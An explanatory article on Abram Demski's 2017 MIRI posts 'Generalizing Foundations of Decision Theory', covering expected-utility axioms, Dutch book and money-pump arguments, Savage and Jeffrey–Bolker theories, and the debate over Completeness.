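# Abram Demski's "Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory"

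## The gap in the case for expected utility

"Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory" is a pair of technical posts that Abram Demski published in 2017 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the mathematics of safe artificial intelligence. Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that deliberates and acts) should choose when it does not know what will happen. On the standard view, a rational agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and utilities to possible outcomes, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. Demski wanted to know how good the arguments for this view are. In the first post, Demski grades the axioms behind it by how well each is justified. In the second, Demski tries to derive the whole theory from the single requirement that no sequence of bets should leave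 the agent worse off by its own standards.

Both posts appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which was then MIRI's research forum. MIRI (2017) listed the first among its research updates on 15 March 2017, and the second had appeared by the end of May. In the continuation, *Complete Class* (2018), Demski wrote that the series aimed to find the weakest assumptions in existing decision theory and see what happens without them.

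### Preference, utility and expected utility

People who use decision theory usually start with probabilities and utilities and calculate what to do. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that the justification for the theory generally starts instead from the agent's preferences and works back to the probabilities and utilities they imply.

A preference compares two options. A ⪯ B means the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B means it finds B strictly better, and A ∼ B means it is indifferent between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent ranks three holidays, with Cardiff first, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options.

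If the numbers record only a ranking, their averages can't be used to compare gambles. Suppose four options have utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5. A coin flip between the options at 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between those at 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Changing the top option's utility from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking the same, but the second flip then averages 5 and looks better. To compare gambles this way, the agent needs utilities that also measure how far apart the options are.

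Frank Ramsey suggested a way to get them in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up later. Offer the agent a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Say this happens at a chance of 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. Bangkok then gets 3/4, because that is the expected utility of the lottery: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1. In general, if a lottery L gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

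EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would describe the same agent.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

All this assumes that the agent values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM) showed in 1944 that this follows from four conditions on preferences over lotteries. The notation {pA, (1−p)B} means a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries.

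- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A.
- Transitivity: its comparisons line up. If A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
- Continuity: some mixture of a worse and a better option is exactly as good as an option in between. If A ⪯ B ⪯ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not change it. For any C and any p above zero, A ⪯ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ⪯ {pB, (1−p)C}.

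(The Encyclopedia prints only the forward half of Independence, but the theorem needs both halves. An agent who cared only whether a lottery gave any chance at all of Cardiff would satisfy the forward half, and no expected utility function fits that agent.)

By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet these four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, only to choose as if it did.

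The holiday example shows how the proof works. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff. By Continuity, Bangkok is exactly as good as some lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, here one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. By Independence, the agent can replace Bangkok with that lottery without changing the rank of the whole. The result is a two-stage lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2, or 7/8, and Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utility of the original lottery is also 7/8. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in the same way to a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, where the chance of Cardiff equals the original lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a larger chance of Cardiff, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

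Two steps in this proof rely on ordinary probability theory. The lotteries come with given probabilities, and the agent must treat a two-stage lottery as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Both assumptions are reasonable in a casino. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts this with a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit in doubtful weather. The probability of storms has to come from the mountaineer's own beliefs, and the VNM theorem does not address whether those beliefs should behave like probabilities.

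### The Dutch book

A different argument covers beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the three basic laws that a probability function Pr has to obey:

- Non-negativity: Pr(A) is never below 0.
- Normalization: if A is a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", then Pr(A) = 1.
- Finite additivity: if A and B are incompatible, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

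Together these laws force the probabilities of rain and of no rain to add up to 1. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. A bookie offers a bet that pays $1 if it rains. Because the agent is 60% confident of rain, it considers 60 cents a fair price and buys the bet. The bookie then offers a bet that pays $1 if it does not rain, and the agent buys that for 60 cents too. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the agent spends $1.20, gets $1 back, and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

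This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. Confidence that is too low also guarantees a loss. If the agent had 40% confidence in each, the bookie would buy the same two bets from it for 80 cents in total and collect $1. If the two confidence levels add up to 100%, the bets together cost $1 and return $1, so the agent loses nothing. More generally, any violation of the probability laws exposes an agent who bets in this way to a sure loss, and obeying the laws prevents this.

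However, the argument depends heavily on the phrase "who bets in this way." The agent moved from 60% confidence to a price of 60 cents because 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $0 = $0.60, which is an expected utility calculation with money standing in for utility. The agent also priced the second bet without regard to the first, although by then it was paying 60 cents to turn an uncertain dollar into a certain one. It would have little reason to do this unless it was adding up expected values.

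### The money pump

The argument for Transitivity doesn't use probabilities. Suppose an agent likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, yet strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. In symbols, A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, but C ≺ A. The agent starts with a ticket to Amsterdam.

1. A trader offers Bangkok for Amsterdam, and the agent accepts.
2. The trader offers Cardiff for Bangkok, and the agent accepts.
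3. The trader offers Amsterdam for Cardiff plus $1. The agent strictly prefers Amsterdam, so some small payment is worth it, and it accepts.

The agent now holds the ticket it started with and has a dollar less, and it loses another dollar each time the trades repeat. Such a sequence is called a money pump. An agent with transitive preferences is safe from this one, because A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C imply A ⪯ C, so it would refuse to pay at the third step.

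The money pump and the Dutch book both appeal to Demski because each points to a harm that the agent itself recognizes as one. But this money pump works only against agents whose rankings are circular. An agent can rank its options consistently and still have no probabilities, and no utilities beyond the ranking itself.

### The circle

Demski's first post begins with this gap. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume probabilities and derive expected utility, while the Dutch book argument assumes expected utility and derives the laws of probability. These results give someone who already accepts either half of the standard theory a strong argument for the other half, but they give no argument to someone who accepts neither.

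Such a person need not be confused or inconsistent. An agent might have 60% confidence in rain and 60% in no rain but, out of caution, never pay more than 50 cents for a $1 bet and never sell one. The bookie can sell it both bets for a total of $1, but will then have to pay $1 back whether or not it rains. The agent avoids a sure loss because it doesn't use the expected utility formula to turn confidence into prices. The VNM theorem doesn't apply to its view of the weather either, since the chances in a lottery have to add up to 1 and this agent's add up to 1.2. If its preferences are also free of cycles, a money pump can't exploit it. There may still be something wrong with this agent, but showing what it is takes a further argument.

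Ramsey proposed axioms in 1926 that would yield probabilities and utilities together, and Leonard Savage published a full theory of that kind in 1954. Demski objects that some of the axioms in this line of work are there because the proofs need them. Demski wanted to argue for as many of the axioms as possible the way Dutch book and money pump arguments do, by showing how an agent who breaks them is harmed.

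### Why it mattered at MIRI

Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory* explains that MIRI studied decision theory because a cluster of unsolved puzzles in it pointed to holes in the current understanding of good reasoning. Giving a machine a finished formula was not the main aim. The institute's technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists decision theory and logical uncertainty as separate research areas, and Demski's project falls between them.

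Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. For example, a sensible person would put the probability that a digit of π nobody has computed is a 0 at about 1/10. But the answer is a matter of pure mathematics, and a strict reading of Normalization requires every logical truth to have probability 1. By the Dutch book argument, this person is irrational. If the digit is 0, a bookie can buy a $1 bet on 0 from them for 10 cents and is certain to gain 90 cents. If it is some other digit, the bookie can sell them the same bet for 10 cents and never has to pay out. A sure loss exists either way, and the only way to avoid all such losses is to know every mathematical truth in advance.

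No physical reasoner can do that. This limitation is part of what MIRI's researchers came to call embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and has limited computing power. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei stands outside his environment, like someone playing a video game, and deals with it only through actions, observations and rewards. Classical decision theory fits him far better than it fits Emmy, who has to think about a world that contains her, using a mind smaller than that world, and who faces some dangers that come from her own thinking.

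For probability, MIRI had recently found a way to relax the requirement. The bookie who exploits the person guessing at π has to know the digit, which takes computation to find. So instead of complete immunity to Dutch books, one can demand only that no bookie with limited computing power can win without limit. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI built this idea into logical induction, published in 2016. Their reasoner posts a price each day for bets on mathematical statements, and revises the prices as it proves more of them. The traders who bet against it are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows only moderately as the days go on. Each may lose only a bounded amount. Traders may sometimes profit from the reasoner's mistakes, but no trader may make unbounded profits.

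Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can meet this standard. The prices of any reasoner that meets it obey the laws of probability in the limit. Well before that, if no fast program can find a pattern in a sequence of digits, the reasoner learns to price each possible digit at its long-run frequency. For example, it comes to price each possible value of a far-off digit of π at about 1/10.

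Demski had worked on logical uncertainty with Garrabrant since before either of them was employed at MIRI, and now hoped to "do the same thing we did with logical induction" for the rest of decision theory. Garrabrant doubted that the analogy would hold. Demski planned first to find an argument in the style of the Dutch book that supported preferences and beliefs together, and then to prove a representation theorem for agents who can't be exploited in this way. Demski left open whether those agents would turn out to have a probability function and a utility function or something more complicated. Only then would it make sense to limit the bookie's computing power. Demski keeps to this order in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, setting out to recover the classical theory first and calling bounded processing power the "eventual goal."

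Demski hoped that an argument against preferences an agent will predictably regret would also support consistency over time, since it seems to rule out plans that the agent's later self will undo. If it does, it might support what MIRI's researchers called updatelessness, the policy of acting as one would have wanted to commit to act before learning one's situation. Demski did not yet argue for this in the first post.

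## Grading the axioms

Demski's first post sorts the axioms of decision theory into three tiers by how well one could defend them to someone who doesn't already accept expected utility.

- Harm: an agent that breaks the axiom ends up worse off by its own standards, as in a Dutch book or a money pump. Demski considers this the best justification an axiom can have.
- Intuition: breaking the axiom seems like a mistake, but nobody has shown that it costs the agent anything.
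- Structure: theorists assume the axiom because their proof needs it. Structural axioms usually require the agent to have a rich enough set of options or propositions.

Demski admits that even the harm arguments have a slightly artificial setup, because they assume the agent can always trade what it wants for money.

Demski models the intuition tier on a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox derived the laws of probability without mentioning bets or decisions. He assumed, for example, that confidence in "A and B" depends only on confidence in A and confidence in B given A. From several such assumptions, he concluded that any sensible system of belief is probability theory in a different notation. Someone who breaks Cox's assumptions seems to be reasoning badly but doesn't lose anything, so Demski ranks the argument below the Dutch book argument. Critics have found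 gaps in Cox's proof. Demski had not worked through these criticisms, but suspected that without the unjustified assumptions, Cox's argument would not rule out infinitely small probabilities.

The table gives Demski's grades for Cox, the four VNM axioms, and the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, in which an agent ranks propositions instead of lotteries.

| Theory | Axiom | Tier | Demski's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
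| VNM | Transitivity | Harm | A money pump exploits agents that break it |
| VNM | Completeness | Structure | Rationality requires only that the agent could fill in its missing preferences consistently |
| VNM | Independence | Intuition | It is a strong principle, but Demski had seen no argument that breaking it does harm |
| VNM | Continuity | Structure | It appeals only to people who already expect expected utility to be right |
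| Cox | Assumptions about belief | Intuition | Breaking them seems wrong but has no bad consequence |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Transitivity | Harm | Same as for VNM |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Completeness | Intuition | None given |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Rich set of propositions | Structure | It lets the proof match preferences to real numbers |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Averaging: "A or B" ranks between A and B | Harm, tentatively | A trader can charge the agent for switches that leave it worse off |
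| Jeffrey–Bolker | Impartiality: a test for equal probability works the same in every context | Structure | It has no appeal unless one already thinks of propositions as having weights |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Continuity | Structure | Same as for the rich set of propositions |

Demski gives Completeness two different grades. He first calls it structural because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible." An agent may leave some pairs of options unranked, as long as it could rank them without breaking Transitivity or any other rational requirement. When Completeness comes up again in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, he puts it in tier two and doesn't explain the change.

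Continuity implies that if an agent prefers $10 to nothing and nothing to death, it would accept some chance of death for $10. Many people reject this, but the Encyclopedia argues that they would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. A commenter on Demski's post defended Continuity on practical grounds, arguing that if it misdescribes your preferences, pretending that it holds changes almost nothing. This seems right for death. An agent that valued its life infinitely more than money would consider the $10 only when choosing between options with exactly the same risk of death, and it would hardly ever face such a choice.

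### Savage's theory

To derive probabilities and utilities together, Savage starts with states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, and consequences, which it cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable stroll to no rain. Taking the umbrella assigns a comfortable stroll to both. The agent's preferences are a ranking of acts.

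Savage works out the agent's beliefs from this ranking. If the agent would rather get a prize if it rains than the same prize if a coin lands heads, it presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads. One of Savage's axioms requires that this choice not depend on the size of the prize. Another implies that there are arbitrarily improbable events, such as particular long runs of coin tosses. Comparing rain with larger or smaller sets of these runs narrows the agent's probability of rain down to a single number.

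The best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle, which is the counterpart for events of the Independence axiom for lotteries. Suppose two bets pay different prizes if it rains, and both pay $5 if it doesn't. Raising the $5 to $50 in both bets must not change which one the agent prefers. In general, if two acts have the same consequence whenever an event doesn't happen, that shared consequence must not affect which act the agent prefers.

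Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique except for its zero and unit, such that the agent ranks each act f by

U(f) = u(f(s₁))P(s₁) + u(f(s₂))P(s₂) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states. The probabilities are only finitely additive: the probability of an infinite list of incompatible events need not equal the sum of their separate probabilities.

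To get this result, Savage must assume that the agent ranks every possible act, meaning every function from states to consequences, and some of these acts make no sense. If "drinking lemonade in hot weather" is a consequence, some act assigns it to states where the weather is cold. Calling the consequence "drinking lemonade" would remove the contradiction, but another axiom requires each consequence to be equally good in every state, and lemonade is better on hot days. Demski doesn't grade Savage's axioms one by one, but the requirement to rank impossible acts looks structural, since only the proof needs it.

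The sure-thing principle also becomes unreasonable if the agent's acts affect how likely the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use length of life as the state, because quitting makes a long life more likely. The state would have to be something like how the smoker's body reacts to smoking. But choosing suitable states requires already knowing which ones the smoker believes are independent of the decision, and Savage's theory was meant to derive the smoker's beliefs from preferences.

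### Jeffrey and Bolker

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 doesn't separate acts, states and consequences. Beliefs and preferences both apply to propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. If a proposition p divides into incompatible cases p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is

Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂)P(p₂ | p) + …

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. The smoker can now use length of life directly, because the formula allows a long life to be more probable given quitting.

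The mathematician Ethan Bolker found axioms that guarantee preferences of this form, and discussed them for philosophers in *A simultaneous axiomatization of utility and subjective probability* (1967). The agent ranks every proposition except the impossible one, and its preferences must satisfy these conditions:

- Ordering: ⪯ is complete and transitive.
- Rich set of propositions: the propositions form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. That is, the set contains the negation of each proposition and the "and" and "or" of any collection of them, even an infinite one, and every possible proposition divides into narrower possible ones.
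- Averaging: let p and q be incompatible. If p ≺ q, then p ≺ (p or q) ≺ q. If p ∼ q, then p ∼ (p or q) ∼ q.
- Impartiality: let p and q be incompatible, with p ∼ q. Suppose (p or r) ∼ (q or r) for some r that is incompatible with both and not equally good. Then (p or r) ∼ (q or r) for every such r.
- Continuity: let each proposition in a sequence p₁, p₂, … imply the next, and let p be the "or" of them all. If q ≺ p ≺ r, then q ≺ pₙ ≺ r for every n beyond some point. The same holds if each proposition follows from the next and p, the "and" of them all, is possible.

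Averaging is plausible because "p or q" can come true only as p or as q. The prospect of going to either Bangkok or Cardiff can't be better than both trips or worse than both. Demski's sketch of a money pump supports only this claim. Bolker's version also rules out a tie between "p or q" and the better or the worse of the two, but they would tie if one of the two had probability zero.

Impartiality is a test for equal probability. Suppose p and q both have desirability 0, and r has desirability 10 and probability 0.1. If p has probability 0.1, then "p or r" has desirability 5, because r makes up half of it. If q has probability 0.3, then "q or r" has desirability 2.5, because r makes up only a quarter of it. The agent is indifferent between the two mixtures only if p and q are equally probable, and then it should be indifferent whatever r is.

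Jeffrey conceded that "the axiom is there because we need it." The Encyclopedia argues that any reasonable person would satisfy it, for roughly the reason in this example. But the example assumes that the agent weighs the parts of a mixture by their probabilities, which a skeptic about expected utility has not granted, so Demski's grade of "structural" seems fair.

Unlike Savage's theorem, Bolker's does not settle what the agent's probabilities are. Here are two descriptions of one agent:

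| | P(rain) | Des(rain) | P(dry) | Des(dry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Second | 0.4 | −3 | 0.6 | 2 |

On both descriptions the agent prefers dry weather, and "rain or dry" has desirability 0. Multiplying the probability of each proposition p by 1 + Des(p)/6 and dividing its desirability by the same number converts the first description into the second. This also works for the agent's other propositions if their desirabilities are all above −6. The new probabilities obey the probability laws, and the new desirabilities keep the old ranking. So we can't tell from the agent's preferences whether it thinks rain is more likely than not. Such conversions are impossible only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

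Savage avoids the problem by attaching the same prize to rain and to dry weather. In Jeffrey's theory, winning a prize in the rain and winning it in dry weather are different propositions, and the agent may value them differently. The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right not to pin down the agent's beliefs uniquely, since preferences alone shouldn't determine them. For those who want unique beliefs, he suggests adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely.

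### Infinitely small probabilities

Bolker's axioms are sufficient for Jeffrey's formula but not necessary. An agent with only finitely many propositions violates the richness axiom, but the formula might still describe it. Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, looked for conditions that hold exactly when a suitable probability and desirability function exist. These conditions cover finite sets of propositions and allow nonstandard numbers, which add infinitely small and infinitely large quantities to the real numbers.

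Domotor's system removes the assumptions about richness, which would seem to be what Demski wanted. But it relies mostly on one complicated axiom, which Demski calls "totally inscrutable" without the paper's notation. The axiom restates what has to be true for the two functions to exist, so the only way to defend it is to defend Jeffrey's theory by some other argument. In Demski's view, this makes all the axioms structural. The numbers are also much less determinate. If an agent ranks only A, B and "A or B", and puts "A or B" strictly between A and B, any positive probabilities for A and B will fit.

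In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2007), the philosopher Richard Bradley treats Savage's and Jeffrey's theories as special cases of a more general one based on conditional probability. Bradley groups the structural assumptions in a few axioms, which supply plenty of "neutral" propositions that work like coin flips for measuring other probabilities. With these, Bradley gets a unique probability function. A separate axiom excludes nonstandard numbers, and Demski notes that one could easily drop it.

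Alan Hájek's *What Conditional Probabilities Could Not Be* (2003) gives another reason to consider infinitely small probabilities. The usual definition of the probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B), which is undefined when P(B) is zero. Suppose a dart lands at random on a line. The probability that it hits the exact midpoint is zero. Given that it hits the midpoint, the probability that it does so is surely 1, but the formula gives 0/0. Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be a basic notion with its own axioms, such as Karl Popper's. However, Vann McGee had shown in *Learning the Impossible* (1994) that Popper's conditional probabilities and nonstandard probabilities translate into each other. If the chance of hitting the midpoint is an infinitely small number ε, the usual definition gives ε/ε, or 1. Hájek dislikes this solution because many different nonstandard functions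 can represent the same beliefs. Demski writes that for readers who don't see that as a problem but find Hájek's other arguments somewhat convincing, McGee's result is another point in favor of infinitely small probabilities.

This suggests that the usual theories exclude such probabilities for mathematical convenience. It gives little reason to think that a rational agent has to use those theories.

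### A money pump for Independence

Demski put Independence in the intuition tier but suspected that someone could find a harm argument for it. An example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 shows that intuition alone supports it unevenly. In the Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
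| L₂ | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2400 for certain. They also prefer L₃ to L₄, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. Together, these preferences violate Independence. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so Independence requires people to ignore that column. Without the last column, L₁ is the same as L₃ and L₂ is the same as L₄, so the two preferences conflict. Jeffrey's Averaging axiom is weaker than Independence and doesn't directly conflict with these preferences.

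A commenter on Demski's post described a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A. A genie charges the agent a penny to switch from the lottery with B to the one with A. If the lottery yields A, the genie offers to replace A with B for another penny.

In Allais's example, suppose the agent starts with L₄ and pays a penny to swap it for L₃. If the ticket is between 35 and 100, the agent gets nothing and has lost the penny. If the ticket is between 1 and 34, the agent now has 33 chances in 34 of $2500. If it is cautious enough to prefer a certain $2400, it pays a second penny to get it. L₄ would have given it the same $2400 without either payment, so whatever the ticket is, the agent ends up a penny or two worse off than if it had kept L₄.

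The commenter noted that the argument requires arbitrarily small payments. It also requires that the agent not plan ahead. If the agent foresees the second offer, it can refuse the first, since it knows it would only end up paying to switch back. Or it can accept the first and resolve to refuse the second, though it would then have to act against its preference when the second offer comes.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter standard: the agent must know in advance what choices it will face. He claims to have compelling money pumps of this kind for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, and treats Continuity separately. But his arguments for the other axioms assume Completeness, so they depend on his argument for it. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* cites an earlier result by Stuart Armstrong, that immunity to a generalized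 money pump is equivalent to the VNM axioms without Continuity.

### The dispute over Completeness

Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Demski's first post, pointed out that the grade for Completeness depends on which relation one starts with. If strict preference is basic, A ⪯ B means only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer A. Completeness then fails only if the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to A, in which case anyone could charge it for swapping them back and forth. But Transitivity becomes doubtful, because its money pump now requires the agent to swap options it may not have compared. If ⪯ is basic instead, A ⪯ B means the agent judges B to be at least as good. The swaps then make sense, but it isn't clear why the agent should have a judgment about every pair.

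*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* requires the agent to pick at least one item from any set it is offered. Demski says this rules out using Kosoy's money pump, but that "the agent has to make a choice" is a decent justification for Completeness anyway.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later rejected this kind of justification. Suppose someone can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. They can still pick one when they have to, but that doesn't mean they consider the two equally good.

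This person seems vulnerable to a money pump. They start with the egg and a dollar, trade them for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley replies that their preferences never forced them to make either trade. They could adopt a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option they have already turned down, so they would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley argues that this policy protects against every money pump for Completeness and never requires acting against a preference. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can reason backward from them.

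Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no "coherence theorems," contrary to a common claim in AI safety. Such theorems would prove that an agent must either maximize expected utility or pursue dominated strategies, meaning strategies that leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The theorems of VNM, Savage and Bolker don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch books and Cox's theorem constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

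One commenter proposed filling the gap by combining the complete class theorem with money pumps for Transitivity and Completeness. The pump for Completeness would rely on the agent making swaps between unranked options that leave it worse off, which Thornley's policy prevents. The pump for Transitivity shows only that preferences shouldn't be circular. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't rank A against C violates Transitivity without having circular preferences. Another commenter thought Thornley was making too much of the wording, since informal statements of theorems usually leave out some assumptions, but agreed that Completeness was open to doubt.

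Gustafsson objected to the policy itself. When the person with the album is offered the egg, the only options left are the album and the egg, and neither is worse than the other. The option of having both the egg and the dollar is gone, so he saw no reason for it to affect the choice. He also pointed out that a desire to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because complete preferences avoid them too. But by the same reasoning, that desire can't justify complete preferences over the policy. The dispute is about whether a rational choice may depend on options that are no longer available.

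Demski would have trouble siding with Gustafsson here. Gustafsson calls the policy a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when one would now prefer to abandon it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* informally equates this with updatelessness, which Demski hoped the new foundations would support.

John Wentworth and David Lorell objected on different grounds in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. Their example is two people who share a pizza and can each veto any trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. The second person will veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and the first will veto trading anchovy for pepperoni, even if these trades would get them from mushroom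 to pepperoni. If they agree in advance to give up their vetoes with the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

Thornley answered that a pair who could foresee the second trade would accept the first one anyway. If they couldn't foresee it, they wouldn't know they had missed anything. The argument therefore works best when someone who can foresee later trades designs an agent that can't.

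*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with proofs. An agent that looks ahead and rules out plans that were strictly worse than another acceptable plan can avoid dominated strategies, even under uncertainty. Critics had also worried that such an agent would gradually complete its preferences as it made choices. The article compares the agent to a mule that can't decide between hay and water and picks one arbitrarily. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable, but it still doesn't prefer the one it picked.

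The classic money pump supports a weaker requirement than Completeness. It exploits an agent whose judgments of "at least as good" form a circle containing at least one strict preference. As *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* notes, Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura showed that preferences avoid such circles exactly when they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. That is most of what "coherently extendible" means, so Demski could have put this weaker requirement in the harm tier and left Completeness among the structural axioms.

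## Deriving expected utility from bets

In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski sets up a game between an agent and a bookie. As in Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions, and the bookie can offer to trade the truth of one proposition for the truth of another. The bookie looks for a series of offers that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Demski argues that if no such series exists, the agent must have probabilities and utilities and follow the expected utility rule.

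### The game

At every point the agent holds a prospect, which consists of a proposition, an amount of money and a collection of bets. For example, it might hold a trip to Bangkok, $5 and a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The bookie chooses the starting prospect, and the game then has two phases.

1. Offers: the bookie presents a set of prospects that includes the one the agent now holds. The agent takes whichever it likes best, and if several tie, the bookie decides among them. The bookie can repeat this with new sets.
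2. Tests: the bookie checks whether propositions are true. If the agent holds "A or B", where A and B are incompatible, a test of A leaves it holding either A or B. Any bets that the test settles pay out.

Demski lets the bookie break ties because an agent that chose among them at random would escape exploitation only by luck.

The definition of regret has two cases. If the agent still has its starting proposition when the tests begin, Demski compares its final prospect with what the starting prospect would have become under the same test results. Someone who spends $10 on a bet that pays $1 if it rains regrets it even if it rains, because they lost $9 and could have lost nothing.

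If the trades changed the proposition, they may also have changed the test results. Suppose the agent starts with A and pays $1 to hold "A and B" instead. A test of B now has to come out true, but only because of the trade, so we can't say the agent could have had "A and B" for free. When trades change the proposition, then, the agent regrets them only if its final prospect is no better than any result the starting prospect could have led to.

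A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that the agent regrets however the tests turn out, and strictly regrets in at least one case. An ordinary Dutch book guarantees a loss, but a generalized one may create only a chance of loss, with no chance of gain.

Demski was not entirely happy with this definition. A more natural definition would call an agent's preferences irrational if other preferences would have done better against the same bookie. But then every possible set of preferences would count as irrational, because a bookie could choose to reward irrational agents.

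### What money has to be like

The proofs need money and bets to behave in certain ways:

- More money is better, and adding the same sum to every option doesn't change the choice.
- If several options tie, subtracting any sum from one of them, however small, rules that one out.
- The agent will pay at least some small sum for anything it strictly prefers, and a large enough sum can outweigh any preference.
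- The value of a bet doesn't depend on how much money the agent has or which other bets it holds.

Demski didn't want these assumptions to restrict how the agent ranks propositions, as ordinary dollars would. For example, an agent that won't accept any extra risk of death for a softer bed values its life infinitely more than the bed, and ordinary dollar amounts can't represent that preference.

Demski therefore allows infinitely large and infinitely small sums of money, and shows that any preferences over propositions can then be extended to money. The agent compares options first by any infinite sums, then by its original preferences, and finally by finite and infinitely small sums. This works even for circular preferences, so the assumptions don't rule those out in advance, and the argument needs the bookie to do so.

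### From choices to values

Demski first shows that the agent's choices from larger sets have to match its choices between pairs. Suppose the agent strictly prefers B to A but picks A from a larger set that includes B. The bookie gives it B, offers the larger set, and then charges a small fee to switch from A back to B. Or suppose the agent passes over A when it strictly prefers nothing in the set to A. The bookie then gives it A and charges it either to switch away from A or to switch back.

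Transitivity follows from the same money pump as in the three holidays example. Completeness follows without a money pump because the rules force the agent to choose.

The proof of Averaging is new. Suppose A is worth $10 to the agent and B is worth $6. If the agent values "A or B" at $12, the bookie starts it with A and charges $1 to switch to "A or B". After the test, the agent has either A or B but has paid $1, so it ends up with $9 or $5 instead of the $10 it would have had by keeping A.

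If the agent values "A or B" at only $4, the bookie starts it with "A or B" and charges $1 to switch to B. The agent ends with $5, when waiting would have left it with $10 or $6. The bookie has to offer B, the worse of the two, because switching to A would leave the agent with $9. That is more than the $6 it might have had by waiting, so the agent would have no regret under Demski's definition.

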